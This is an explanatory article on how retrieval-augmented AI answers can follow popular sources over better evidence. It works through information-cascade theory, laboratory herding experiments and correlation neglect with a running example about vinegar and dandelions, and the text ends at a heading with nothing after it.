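# When AI answers built on popular sources follow the crowd instead of the evidence

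## How an AI answer is built from retrieved sources

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents that look relevant to a question and passes them, along with the question, to a language model, an AI system that produces text. The model then writes the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI Overviews and Microsoft's Bing chatbot among the products that use RAG.

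Forum users have voted on the fetched documents and other websites have linked to them, so they are rarely a neutral sample of what people know. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews economists' work since 1992 on what happens when people can see and copy each other's choices. The central result of that work is that a group of fully rational people can settle on a wrong choice even when they collectively have enough information to make the right one. An AI answer built on popular sources can repeat that kind of mistake, but it can also be right, because crowds are often right.

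### From question to answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) exists because a model's built-in knowledge, which it can state without looking anything up, stops growing when training ends. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, give a client's files and yesterday's news as examples of what this knowledge cannot include. They also point out that a model that relies on this knowledge alone cannot show which passage supports its answer.

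Suppose someone asks an AI search service whether household vinegar kills dandelions for good. Software has already collected web pages, cut the long ones into passages and stored them in a searchable index. The answer will almost certainly leave out anything that isn't in that index.

The system then turns the question into one or more search queries. Google's guide for website owners describes sending several related queries at once. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The wording of a query affects which sources it finds. A search for vinegar weedkiller recipes will return pages by enthusiasts, while a search for whether dandelion roots survive vinegar might return pages by people who checked whether they do.

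Next, the retriever chooses and orders the documents. It may match the words of the query or compare numerical representations of meaning so that "weedkiller" can match "herbicide". Many systems do both. A second program often reorders the results. The system then adds the top passages to the context, the text the model reads before it answers, usually by pasting them next to the question.

Developers have reason to keep that list short, because models use long contexts poorly and tend to miss material in the middle. In its remedies ruling in the Google antitrust case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) summarised testimony from Eddy Cue of Apple, who described a typical version in which the search index returns the first ten or so hits and the model reads those. A page ranked fortieth has no influence on the answer, however good it is. A Microsoft witness added that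 AI products treat search results as fact, so errors in the results carry through to the answer.

Newer systems follow a less rigid sequence. In what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. If every vinegar page repeats the same tip, the model could look for someone who dug up the root to check it, or it could take the agreement as a reason to stop searching.

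### Where popularity enters

A popularity signal is a vote count, link count, rank or similar indicator of how many others chose something. Such signals can affect nearly every step of building an AI answer.

Reddit Answers, a search feature on the discussion site Reddit, responds to a question by retrieving posts and comments and combining them into one answer with quotations and links. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) stress that voting, ranking and moderation have already shaped this material by the time the system searches it. A comment may be prominent partly because early readers happened to see it and upvote it, so a system that favours prominent comments also favours those that benefited from this early attention.

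Web search has less visible equivalents, several of which were put on record in the Google case. PageRank scores a page by how many links point to it and how important the linking pages are. Navboost uses 13 months of data to tally what users clicked after each query. Google also uses popularity and quality signals to decide how often its software revisits a page. The court could say little about Google's signal named "popularity" because no witness explained it, though two exhibits suggested that it draws on visits recorded by the Chrome browser and on counts of links.

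User clicks influence which web results Google supplies to its Gemini models. Google retrieves these results with FastSearch, which is quicker than ordinary search but retrieves fewer documents and gives lower-quality results. FastSearch relies on RankEmbed, a ranking model that Google trained on users' clicks and queries and on scores from human raters. RankEmbed learned from this data which pages suit which questions, rather than simply ranking pages by clicks. It helped most with rare queries, where raw popularity is of little use.

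Obscure sources may be missed before retrieval begins. "When sources are less common, we may not know that they even exist," an OpenAI witness told the court about building a search index.

Counts can also appear in the text itself. If a retrieved passage contains the words "2,300 upvotes", the model processes them like any other words. Users may see these counts too. Reddit Answers, for example, lists its source threads with their scores and numbers of comments.

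Finally, some websites and brands appear far more often than others in a model's training data, and the name alone can sway what the model picks. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, on searches for products, hotels and scholarly papers. Among items that met the same requirements and held the same position in the results, every model selected some sources more often than others. The study also compared pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement, counting only cases where the model chose exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured source and the better one from a disfavoured source, models chose the worse item 68% of the time at the median. When the sources were reversed, they chose it 2% of the time. Putting a favoured source's name on identical content also raised its chances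 of being selected.

Fame alone doesn't seem to explain these preferences. All 12 models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, and half avoided Expedia, which is also well known. Some of the preferences look like a reasonable use of reputation. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models favoured a computational linguistics conference for papers on that subject and a computer vision conference for papers on vision.

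### Why following the majority is often sensible

Each of these signals is reasonable on its own. The classic argument for following a majority is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet gave in 1785. If many judges decide independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more reliable than any one of them. For example, if eleven independent judges are each right 70% of the time, a majority of them (at least six) will be right about 92% of the time.

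If eleven gardeners each tried vinegar on their own dandelions and eight report that the plants died, a system can sensibly follow the majority unless there is a good reason not to.

Both conditions matter. If ten of the eleven gardeners never tried vinegar and just repeated the first, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one gardener. If the question misleads people, so that each gardener is right only 40% of the time, the majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time, and adding more gardeners lowers that further. Whether vinegar kills dandelions could easily be such a question, because the leaves wither within a day and people post their success that evening, but the root sends up new leaves weeks later.

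### Evidence that the majority claim leaves out

Private evidence is information that bears on the answer but that the visible majority claim does not reflect. In the economic theory, it is what one person knows and the others cannot see. In a RAG system, it need not be secret and comes in three forms.

A retriever can miss a low-ranked document with first-hand evidence, such as a comment with two votes from a gardener who dug up the plants a month later and found living roots. If it does, the model doesn't see the comment when it writes the answer, even though the comment is public. Google tells website owners that a first-hand review adds something a summary of existing content does not. Audits of deployed products are needed to find out whether search systems actually reward such accounts.

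A model can also draw on its built-in knowledge. For example, it may have learned from botany texts that dandelions regrow from the root, even if none of the retrieved pages mention it. Wang and colleagues note that, in earlier research, models faced with conflicting documents sometimes used this knowledge to choose between them and sometimes chose arbitrarily.

However, a model's built-in knowledge is an unreliable check on popular opinion because it comes largely from the same web. The court heard that models are reasonably accurate about things they saw often in training and struggle with lesser-known ones. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' judgments of which names are popular with counts from an openly published training corpus, and found that these judgments depend largely on how often the names occur in the training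 text.

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are more likely to choose wrong answers that are famous. They kept multiple-choice questions and their correct answers fixed and varied the fame of the wrong options, measured by Wikipedia page views. They report that when all three wrong options were more famous than the right one, models chose popular wrong answers 66% of the time. That figure overstates the effect of fame, because every wrong option in this condition was popular by design, so any error counted as choosing a popular answer.

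Accuracy is a better guide to how strongly famous options attract a model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 65.1% when the wrong options were drawn at random, 58.7% when they were the famous ones and 67.3% when the right answer was the most famous. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about seven points in the same comparison, while several small open models, such as Llama-3-8B, hardly changed. Fame therefore has a modest effect on some models, at least on questions about named people and things. These models are older than those in use at the end of 2026.

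The third form is a document the user supplies, such as a soil report, a contract or a set of test results. People who voted on a forum thread could not have taken it into account. It may be the best evidence in the context but still be only one document alongside nine that agree with each other.

### Three ways an answer can follow the crowd

In an information cascade, it is rational for people to follow others' visible choices regardless of their own evidence. Herding is a broader term for people converging on one choice because others made it, whether or not the copying is rational. In the simplest cascade models, people decide one after another, and each sees what earlier people chose but not what they knew.

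Online sources fit this picture fairly well. Posts and votes are visible choices, but the reasons behind them are often hidden. An upvote may come from someone who ran an experiment or from someone who liked the joke. The answering model is a late observer that has to produce an answer from the accumulated choices.

The fit is imperfect because posts, unlike votes, can give reasons. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast two cases. When everyone can see the evidence earlier people had, people eventually settle on the right choice. When only earlier choices are visible, a few early movers can lead everyone to the wrong one. A RAG system falls somewhere between the two, depending partly on what its retriever selects. With ten bare verdicts, the model has only people's choices to go on, whereas ten accounts of what happened to actual dandelions give it some of the evidence.

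That helps only if the model gives sound reasons enough weight. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) added either a bare wrong answer or fabricated evidence for that answer to medical questions. GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong option 49% of the time after the bare answer and 21% of the time after the fabricated evidence, and results for two other models differed in the same direction. This is discouraging, but only weak evidence of how models treat sound reasons, because fabricated evidence may be easier to recognize as wrong than a bare assertion, which gives the model nothing to check.

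An AI answer can agree with the crowd for three different reasons. In the simplest case, the model answers yes because seven of the ten documents it read support that answer. The answer may be wrong, and the method of counting may be poor, but a single answer that sides with a majority is not a cascade. If the seven authors each reached their view independently, Condorcet's argument supports the answer.

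An answer can also reflect a cascade that formed earlier among people. Suppose the first two commenters said vinegar works. Later readers upvoted the tip, including some whose own dandelions had returned and who reasonably concluded that they had done something wrong. By the time the retriever finds the thread, it has hundreds of votes that add little information to the first two comments. The model did not start this cascade and may have weighed its context carefully. Telling this case from the first would require an independent baseline of what people would have said without seeing others' choices, which a finished thread does not contain.

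Finally, a new cascade can form when AI answers influence later sources or choices. People read that vinegar works and repeat it in posts and articles, which the retriever finds the next time someone asks. Song and colleagues suggest that models' selections could also feed back into training and strengthen the preferences that produced them, but they did not test this. This is a cascade in the strict sense, as the inherited kind is, only if later people or systems rationally set aside their own evidence. For example, a gardener might see dandelions grow back after using vinegar, but trust the AI answer more and post nothing. The next search then won't find what the gardener saw.

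## How rational people come to ignore their own evidence

A gardener whose dandelions grow back after a dose of vinegar may be reasoning correctly if she still believes the crowd that says vinegar works. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how, using a model simple enough to work through by hand. The economist Abhijit Banerjee published a different model with much the same conclusion that year. In both models, people copy each other only because other people's choices carry information, not because they enjoy conforming or fear standing out.

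### Three gardeners

Suppose gardeners take turns posting "yes" or "no" on a forum about whether vinegar kills dandelions for good, and both answers are equally likely to be right at the start. Before posting, each gardener runs one test at home, which points to the truth with probability p, where p is more than one half. We use 0.7 here. Errors in different gardeners' tests are independent. Each gardener wants only to be right, and sees the earlier posts in order but not the tests behind them.

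Ann goes first, with only her own test to go on, so she posts what it showed and Bob can work out her result. Say she posted yes. If Bob's test also worked, he posts yes too. If it failed, the two results cancel out and leave him at fifty-fifty, and in this version of the model he tosses a coin.

Carol is third. If Ann said yes and Bob said no, Carol can tell that their tests disagreed, because Bob would have contradicted Ann only if his own test had failed. The two posts cancel, so Carol, like Ann, has only her own test to go on.

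But suppose Ann and Bob both said yes, and Carol's dandelions grew back. If vinegar works, there is a 59.5% chance that the first two posts are both yes. That includes 49% from two successful tests and 10.5% from a success followed by a failure and a coin flip that lands on yes. If vinegar doesn't work, the chance is 19.5%. So the two posts favour the claim by about 3 to 1, while Carol's failed test counts against it by 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1. Combining these, she should put the chance that vinegar works at 57%, so she posts yes. She would also have posted yes after a successful test, so her post no longer depends on her test. This is called an information cascade.

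Dan, who comes fourth, can work out that Carol would have said yes whatever she found, so he learns nothing from her post. He and everyone after him therefore face the same problem she did.

Whether a gardener follows her own test depends only on the number of yeses minus the number of noes. If they are equal, she follows her test. If one side leads by one and her test disagrees, the evidence is tied and she tosses a coin. If one side leads by two or more, she joins that side whatever her test shows. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a newcomer who sees only this margin has all the useful information in the full history. But a margin of 2,300 gives her no more evidence than a margin of two, because the other 2,298 people were copying.

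### Right three times in four, however long the line

The chance that the crowd settles on the right answer follows from the first two posts. Suppose the claim is true. Then there are three possibilities:

- Both gardeners say yes, with probability p² + ½p(1 − p), which is 0.595 when p is 0.7.
- Both say no, with probability (1 − p)² + ½p(1 − p), which is 0.195.
- They split, with probability p(1 − p), which is 0.21.

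After a split, the third and fourth gardeners start again with the same odds. The splits therefore only delay the result, and the chance of ending in a correct cascade is the first probability divided by the sum of the first two:

P(correct cascade) = p(1 + p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

For p = 0.7 this is 0.595 / 0.79, or about 75%. The chance that ten gardeners have posted without starting a cascade is 0.21^5, or about 1 in 2,400. Since a cascade has almost certainly started by then, the ten-thousandth gardener is no more likely to be right than the eleventh.

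The table compares this with a majority vote among eleven gardeners who each report their own test without seeing anyone else's.

| How often one test is right | How often a cascade is right | How often a majority of eleven independent tests is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 75% |
| 70% | 75% | 92% |
| 80% | 86% | 99% |
| 90% | 94% | over 99.9% |

Watching everyone else raises a gardener's accuracy from 70% to 75%, although there was enough information available to raise it close to 100%. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that at any value of p, people who see only each other's choices get less than half of the possible improvement. When tests are very noisy, they get almost none of it.

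If the gardeners post their test results as well as their verdicts, Carol still says yes after seeing two successes and getting a failure herself, but Dan can now count her failure. The next failure is also recorded, and with a hundred visible tests the majority would be wrong less than once in ten thousand tries.

The gap between what people found and what they post is widest when the cascade is wrong. Suppose vinegar doesn't work, but nearly all of a thousand gardeners post that it does. About 700 of the thousand tested it at home and saw it fail. Each gardener is still right to post that it works, given what she can see. Carol gains nothing from giving Dan useful information, so she doesn't take his interests into account. Economists call this an information externality.

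### What the result depends on

Such a complete breakdown needs some fairly specific conditions, and relaxing them does not always help as much as one might expect.

The group stops learning partly because a bare yes doesn't show how confident someone is. If the gardeners posted probabilities instead, Ann would write 70% after a success, Bob would write 84% after a second success, and Carol would write 70% or 93%, depending on her own test. Dan could then work out Carol's result from her number, and the group would keep learning.

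Adding a few more options may make the problem worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider people who choose a number between 0 and 1 and lose the square of their distance from the truth, which is either 0 or 1. If the only options are 0 and 1 and each test is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), Ann follows her test and expects to lose 0.3. If she can also choose one half, she expects to lose only 0.25 by doing so, whatever her test showed. So she picks one half, nobody learns anything from her, and everyone after her does the same. At this level of accuracy, five options work much better than three. But when each test is right only 51% of the time, even 49 options are no better than three.

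Banerjee's model shows that people can follow the crowd even when they have a continuous range of choices. In the model, people look for a single correct point on a line. Some have no information, and others have a tip that is either exactly right or pure noise, but they can't tell which. Only the exact point earns a reward, so someone who sees an earlier person's pick has no reason to choose a point near it. They either copy the pick exactly or ignore it. Their choices therefore don't reveal slight doubts, and the group can settle on the wrong point.

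The second condition is that people see others' choices but not the reasons for them. One real case in the survey is the kidney waiting list, where patients have turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them had. An earlier patient may have refused for reasons unrelated to the kidney's quality, but the next patient sees only the refusal.

The third is that nobody's private evidence is ever very strong. In the dandelion example, a test can shift the odds by at most 7 to 3 in either direction. Once the crowd's choices favour one answer by more than that, as two yeses do at about 3 to 1, no test result can change anyone's mind. In general, a person multiplies the odds implied by other people's choices by the odds implied by her own evidence. If her own evidence can shift the odds only up to some limit, she ignores it once other people's choices have shifted them further than that.

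Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, studied what happens when there is no ceiling on the strength of private evidence. Suppose that most gardeners have weak tests, but a very few have dug up roots under a hundred treated plants, and there is always some small chance of even stronger evidence. Then no amount of agreement can guarantee that the next person will go along with it. Each further yes is slightly informative, because it shows that the person didn't have overwhelming evidence for no. A single no after a long run of yeses is very informative, because only someone with excellent evidence would have posted it. The group eventually settles on the truth with probability one, whereas if private evidence has a ceiling, the group can settle permanently on the wrong answer.

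This result is less comforting than it looks. "Eventually" may be a very long time, and when very strong evidence is rare enough, the average wait for even one correct choice can be infinite. No one could tell from data whether decisive evidence is extremely rare or doesn't exist, so Bikhchandani and colleagues treat the choice between the two assumptions as mostly a matter of convenience. And if collecting evidence takes any effort or money, people will at some point stop doing it. A gardener who thinks the forum is 95% likely to be right won't spend an afternoon digging up roots to check, however convincing the roots would have been.

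In an intermediate case, private evidence varies in strength by small degrees, up to a limit. People may never ignore their own evidence completely, but they need increasingly extreme evidence to go against the crowd. Such evidence becomes so unlikely that, from some point on, everyone makes the same choice, which may be wrong. The survey's term for this is a limit cascade, and to an outside observer it looks the same as an ordinary cascade.

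These models also assume that everyone wants the same thing. Smith and Sørensen found that when people want different things, a group can get stuck without agreeing on anything. If some gardeners want the root dead and others just want the leaves to shrivel before a party, a stranger's yes or no is ambiguous. Beliefs can then settle at a point where past choices don't decide the matter for anyone, and each kind of person keeps splitting between the two options forever. Smith and Sørensen call this confounded learning.

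The last condition is that everyone sees the same posts and knows who went first. This gives Ann great influence, because everyone can tell that she acted on her own test alone. Srivathsan, Cranefield and Pitt (2021), in *A Bayesian model of information cascades*, simulated lines of 100 people who suspected that others had chosen before the first person they could see. This suspicion weakened the first visible person's influence and delayed the effects of cascades, though cascades remained likely. The results changed more when people usually, but not always, picked the option with more evidence behind it. Cascades still formed when private signals were right 80% or 90% of the time, but less accurate signals led to a lopsided majority instead.

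Real forums break this condition. A reader who sees a thread sorted by score may not know which comment came first, and so can't identify the people who had nobody to copy. But in the simple model, cascades can form even if each person sees only the last few choices.

### Why a small amount of new evidence can break a cascade

A cascade contains very little information, however many people have joined it. In the dandelion example, a thousand yeses rest on one successful test and one that was probably successful. If a garden magazine then publishes a single failed test, no more reliable than any gardener's own, the odds in favour of vinegar fall from about 3 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1. That is low enough for the next gardener's own test to decide what she posts, so posts start to add new information again.

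Bikhchandani and colleagues call cascades fragile for this reason, and they calculated how much occasional public evidence would help. If private signals are right 75% of the time and there is no public information, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. If an average of one extra signal of the same quality becomes public over those thousand choices, the probability rises to 0.86. With an average of ten, or one for every hundred people, it rises to 0.98, so most of the errors disappear.

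Even the possibility that the right answer has changed can overturn a consensus. Suppose that after a hundred people have chosen, there is a 10% chance that someone redraws the right answer at random, which means a 5% chance that it changes. The next person can no longer rely on the old consensus and goes back to her own evidence. A new cascade then forms, and the chance that it reverses the old one is more than 9%, nearly twice the chance that the right answer changed.

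The clearest difference between cascades and other explanations of conformity is that a cascade with a million followers is no sturdier than one with three. When people behave alike because others punish deviants, because they benefit from using what everyone else uses, or because they like fitting in, a bigger crowd is harder to move. One possible example of a cascade comes from a New Mexico village where 84 farmers could switch to a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share growing it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse.

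More public evidence can only help once a cascade has started, but the same evidence at the very beginning may do harm. Suppose Ann's test is right 71% of the time and everybody else's 70%. Bob has no reason to contradict her, and neither does anyone else, so the whole line copies Ann and is right 71% of the time, compared with 75% if her test had been no better than the rest. The survey describes an old remedy. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges couldn't simply follow their elders.

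All of this assumes that people know how little evidence a long run of agreement provides. Someone who mistakes a thousand people agreeing for a thousand successful tests won't be swayed by one failure reported in a magazine. Experiments can test whether real people make that mistake.

### What people do in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model with urns in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held the reverse, so a single draw pointed to the correct urn two times in three. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Six participants then took turns to look privately at one ball drawn from it, put it back, and announce a guess about which urn it was. They were paid for guessing correctly. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses made one possible. So people do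 abandon their own evidence to follow a visible majority, at least when an experimenter has told them exactly how reliable everyone's evidence is.

Dozens of variations followed, and they suggest that people go against their own signal to copy others less readily than they should. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants in 13 experiments. With so many decisions, he could check which choice had paid more in each situation, instead of assuming that everyone else in the line was rational. When the evidence favoured copying others over trusting their own signal, participants made the wrong choice more often than not. Weizsäcker put their earnings in these situations at 53% of what was possible, about what they would have made by tossing a coin. Participants went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were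 better than 2 to 1, although any odds better than even should have been enough.

That last number is probably too pessimistic. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) pointed out in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on his paper, that he had estimated the accuracy of the private signals from the experimental data, although participants had been told the true figure. With few rounds per situation, chance can make these estimates quite wrong. In four of the experimental conditions, they implied that even the first person in line should have bet against her own signal, which makes no sense. Worse, simulated players with entirely correct beliefs would have looked biased by this measure.

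With the true accuracies and a nearly identical set of 30,683 decisions, participants made the best choice 60% of the time when they should have followed others, up from 44% in the original analysis. They switched when their own signal had a 61% chance of being wrong, compared with 68% before. They earned 87% of what was possible when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have trusted themselves. The bias remained after the correction but was much smaller than Weizsäcker's paper suggests. In a later experiment that collected almost 20,000 decisions in a single set-up, the same researchers found hardly any bias.

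None of this work could show whether people copy too much, because in the standard design a long run of matching guesses should nearly always outweigh a person's own signal. *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2018) used a design that could. Seven participants guessed in public, using signals that were right two times in three. Eight others watched them and then guessed in private, using their own signals, which could be weak (right 57% of the time), medium (67%) or strong (86%).

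A strong signal favours one answer by 6 to 1. A medium signal favours one by 2 to 1, and the public guesses never revealed more information than about two medium signals, or roughly 4 to 1. A person with a strong signal should therefore stick to it no matter how many people disagree. Yet the average participant with a strong signal followed the majority once the guesses against them outnumbered the others by four or more. These participants would have done better without seeing anyone else's guesses. Participants with weak signals made the opposite error. They followed a single contrary guess only slightly more than half the time, even though it was clearly better evidence than their own signal.

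The watchers divided about equally into people who learned well from others, people who followed the crowd too much, and people who relied too much on themselves. Follow-up experiments traced the excessive herding mainly to errors in how people draw inferences from guesses and combine evidence. The herding was even stronger when participants knew that the public guesses came from computers programmed to be perfectly rational.

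People also underuse others' evidence when they don't have to infer what it is. In *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2022) had two people gather information separately and then share it before making private decisions. Participants responded substantially less to facts their partner had found than to equally relevant facts they had found themselves, even when they watched the partner find them. So doubts about whether strangers are reasoning well can't entirely explain the bias in cascade experiments.

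The 1992 model is therefore better as a benchmark than as a description of people. Its central result is a point of logic, which experiments can't refute, but its predictions of behaviour are off in two ways that have opposite effects on the group. Leaning on one's own weak evidence hurts the individual but helps everyone later in the line. If Bob always posted his own result instead of tossing a coin when torn, the chance of a correct cascade at p = 0.7 would rise from 75% to 84%. Real groups with modest private evidence may thus do somewhat better than the model predicts.

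Joining a large majority despite having strong evidence against it helps nobody. In theory, a well-informed person breaks a wrong cascade. The participants with strong signals were in that position, but they tended to join the majority against them when it was large. Their guesses were private, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have affected the people after them. But if well-informed people behave this way in public, a wrong consensus with many followers will be harder to dislodge than the theory predicts.

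## Why copied claims look like independent evidence

A large majority may win over well-informed people because a hundred people agreeing looks like a hundred pieces of evidence. In the gardeners' cascade, a hundred yeses justify only about 75% confidence, because those after the first two add no evidence. A reader who treated each post as a separate test would multiply the odds by 7/3 a hundred times and get more than 10^36 to 1.

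That reader is using naive counting, treating every agreeing source as independent evidence even though some copied others. Rational and naive readers of the thread both conclude that vinegar works, so you can tell them apart only when better evidence turns up. If a botanist who is right 90% of the time says that vinegar doesn't work, the rational reader's confidence that it works should fall to 25%, while the naive reader's will barely move.

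### Certainty that grows with each copy

In *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, Eyster and Rabin (2010) worked out what happens when everyone in a line makes this mistake. The people in their model want to be right and know that others have evidence, but they fail to consider that those others were also reading earlier posts.

Suppose the gardeners post how confident they are, and their tests vary so much in quality that any level of confidence could come from one good test. Rational gardeners would eventually learn the truth. Now suppose the gardeners are naive, and each test actually run happens to be right 70% of the time. Ann's test works, and she posts 70%. Bob's works too, and he correctly posts 84%. Carol's test fails. She treats Ann's and Bob's figures as separate findings, although Bob's already includes Ann's test. She therefore posts 84%, when the right answer is 70%.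 Dan's test also fails, and he posts 97%. A fifth gardener's test fails too, and that gardener posts 99.9%, although two successes and three failures justify a belief of only 30%.

From the second person on, person k counts the first person's evidence 2^(k−2) times. The tenth gardener therefore counts Ann's test 256 times.

Eyster and Rabin simulated this process with private evidence that could be arbitrarily strong. In about 11% of runs, the naive group became certain of the wrong answer. By the tenth person, 11% of naive people gave the correct answer less than a 5% chance, compared with 0.2% of rational people. *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”* (Sánchez Peña, 2026) closed a gap in the proof that naive beliefs always end in certainty, right or wrong.

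Rational people can't be both confident and wrong very often. If both answers start out equally likely, someone who reasons correctly will be 99% sure of a wrong answer at most about 1% of the time. A rational cascade like the gardeners' goes wrong more often, but its members are also much less sure. Naive groups can be both confident and frequently wrong, and reading other people's posts can even leave them worse off. If the penalty for an error is the fourth power of its size, which penalizes large errors far more than small ones, someone who ignored all the evidence and always answered "50%" would receive a penalty of 1/16, while the naive group's average penalty in the simulation is eventually about 1/9.

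This seems to clash with the laboratory finding that people give others' choices too little weight compared with their own evidence. Eyster and Rabin argue that both errors can occur together. A person may give her own test too much weight and still count the earliest of other people's tests far too often. The second error matters more in the long run because it determines whose evidence the group keeps repeating. They also say that their model is deliberately extreme and leaves out other mistakes people make.

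Avoiding the error can mean believing a lower figure than anyone posted. Suppose Ann posts 70%, and Bob and Carol each read her post but not each other's. Both then post 50%. Each must have had a failed test that cancelled out Ann's success. That makes two failures and one success, so a reader should believe 30%. A naive reader would settle on 70%. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) summarise a general result that in nearly all settings, rational people imitate others only to a limited degree and often do the opposite of what some earlier people did. But the reader has to know who read whom. Otherwise, the three posts look like one favourable result and two neutral ones.

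### Being heard often counts as being right

People who talk repeatedly can make the same mistake even if they don't make their decisions one after another. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) use the term persuasion bias for a failure to account for repetition in the information one receives. In their model, a person's influence on the group depends on her connections as well as her accuracy.

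*An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks* (Brandts, Giritligil and Weber, 2015) tested the model with groups of four. Each participant got one noisy number and then exchanged estimates for sixteen rounds, along links that everyone could see on a diagram. The best estimate gives each starting number a weight of 25%. If people instead keep averaging what they hear, the model predicts unequal weights whenever some have more listeners than others.

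In one network, the first person had three listeners, the second had one, and the third and fourth had two each. The model predicted influence weights of 38%, 7%, 19% and 36%, respectively, and the researchers estimated 36%, 7%, 22% and 34% from the later rounds. The fourth person had more influence than the third because one of her two listeners was the first person, whom everybody heard. Google's PageRank weights links in much the same way.

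The groups moved closer together but never reached full agreement, and an earlier experiment by Corazzini and others had produced different results. In that experiment, people who listened to many others gained influence, and the number given by the most listened-to person got a weight of 27%, where persuasion bias predicted 42%. Brandts and colleagues ran that network again with 76 new participants and got 46%. The model does worse on a broader prediction, that people's opinions on all issues will line up on a single left-right scale. In *An indirect test of the persuasion bias*, Page (2020) checked this in a large French survey taken just before a presidential election and found opinions far from one-dimensional. Double counting in small groups has better support than the model's account of how a whole society's opinions develop.

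### People correct distortion better than repetition

In most herding experiments, participants have to guess how other people think. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) removed that difficulty by using computers. Participants estimated how many items an imaginary container held. Four equally reliable computers, A to D, each produced a noisy estimate. A control group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and reports from three intermediaries, each of which had averaged A's estimate with one from another computer. Three newspapers would overlap in a similar way if each combined the same press agency story with one source of its own. Participants knew exactly how the reports were made and could work back to the original estimates.

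In one task the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Simply averaging these gives 9.88, because A's number gets 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. The median answer was 9.2, compared with 8 in the control group. (The container held 10 items, so in this task the mistake happened to help.)

The median participant who received overlapping reports scored 0.68 across ten tasks, on a scale where 0 means a correct answer and 1 means complete neglect of the overlap. The control group's median was 0.05. Tripling the stakes hardly changed this. The group with overlapping reports earned 10.25 euros on average, compared with 12.92 euros for the control group.

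Difficulty with arithmetic doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the errors. When the intermediaries multiplied the numbers by 1.5 instead of mixing them, nearly everyone undid the distortion. In another version, machines added a known constant to the overlapping reports, and participants typically subtracted the constant but still double-counted A. A short hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries do cut the median score to 0.09, and in a simpler version of the task the median was zero without any hint. Most people don't notice the repetition, but they can correct for it once they do. Enke and Zimmermann estimated that about 17% of participants were close to fully rational, while the other 83% had an average score of 0.79.

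The mistake also distorted prices when 288 people traded assets whose value they had to work out from the same kinds of reports. Overlapping reports pushed prices too high or too low, in the predicted direction, even though the traders learned the true value after every round. In a test closer to ordinary reading, described in Enke and Zimmermann's 2013 working paper, participants estimated Germany's economic growth from two newspaper articles about overlapping forecasts and again gave the overlap too little weight.

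### Ten documents about vinegar

Suppose a retriever returns ten documents on whether vinegar kills dandelions for good, and seven say yes while three say no. Each original investigation is right 70% of the time, and the two answers are equally likely before any document is read. How language models treat such a set has to be tested, but the correct answer follows from how the documents were produced.

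If all ten are independent, each yes multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each no divides them by 7/3. Three of the yeses cancel the three noes, and the remaining four yeses give odds of (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1, which is a 97% chance that yes is right.

Now suppose that all seven yes documents repeat one investigation, and that their writers would have repeated it whatever it found. There is then one investigation for yes and three for no. The odds that yes is right are (7/3)^(−2), or about 1 to 5.4, which is a 16% chance. The ten documents could have the same text in both cases.

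| How the seven yes documents arose | Chance that yes is right | After adding a no source that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Seven independent investigations | 97% | 77% |
| One investigation, repeated | 16% | 2% |

The last column adds an eleventh document, perhaps from someone who dug up roots under many treated plants. This document divides the odds of yes by 9. After reading it, a naive counter still gives yes a 77% chance, when the right figure could be 2%.

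Copying does not always favour the wrong side. If the three noes were copies of each other and the seven yeses were independent, the probability of yes would be above 99%. A copy can also carry some information if the writer checked the claim first, or would have left it out if it had looked false.

Often a reader only suspects copying. Suppose the seven documents use the same photograph, and before reading their conclusions, the reader thinks it equally likely that they all came from one investigation or that they merely share a picture. If all seven say yes, the probability that yes is true is 17%, close to the 16% for copies and far below the 97% for independent investigations. This is because their agreement is strong evidence of copying. Seven independent investigations, each right 70% of the time, will all say yes only 8% of the time even when yes is true, whereas seven copies always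 agree. Even if the reader had put the chance of copying at only 10%, the probability of yes would be 27%.

### When a majority outweighs a better source

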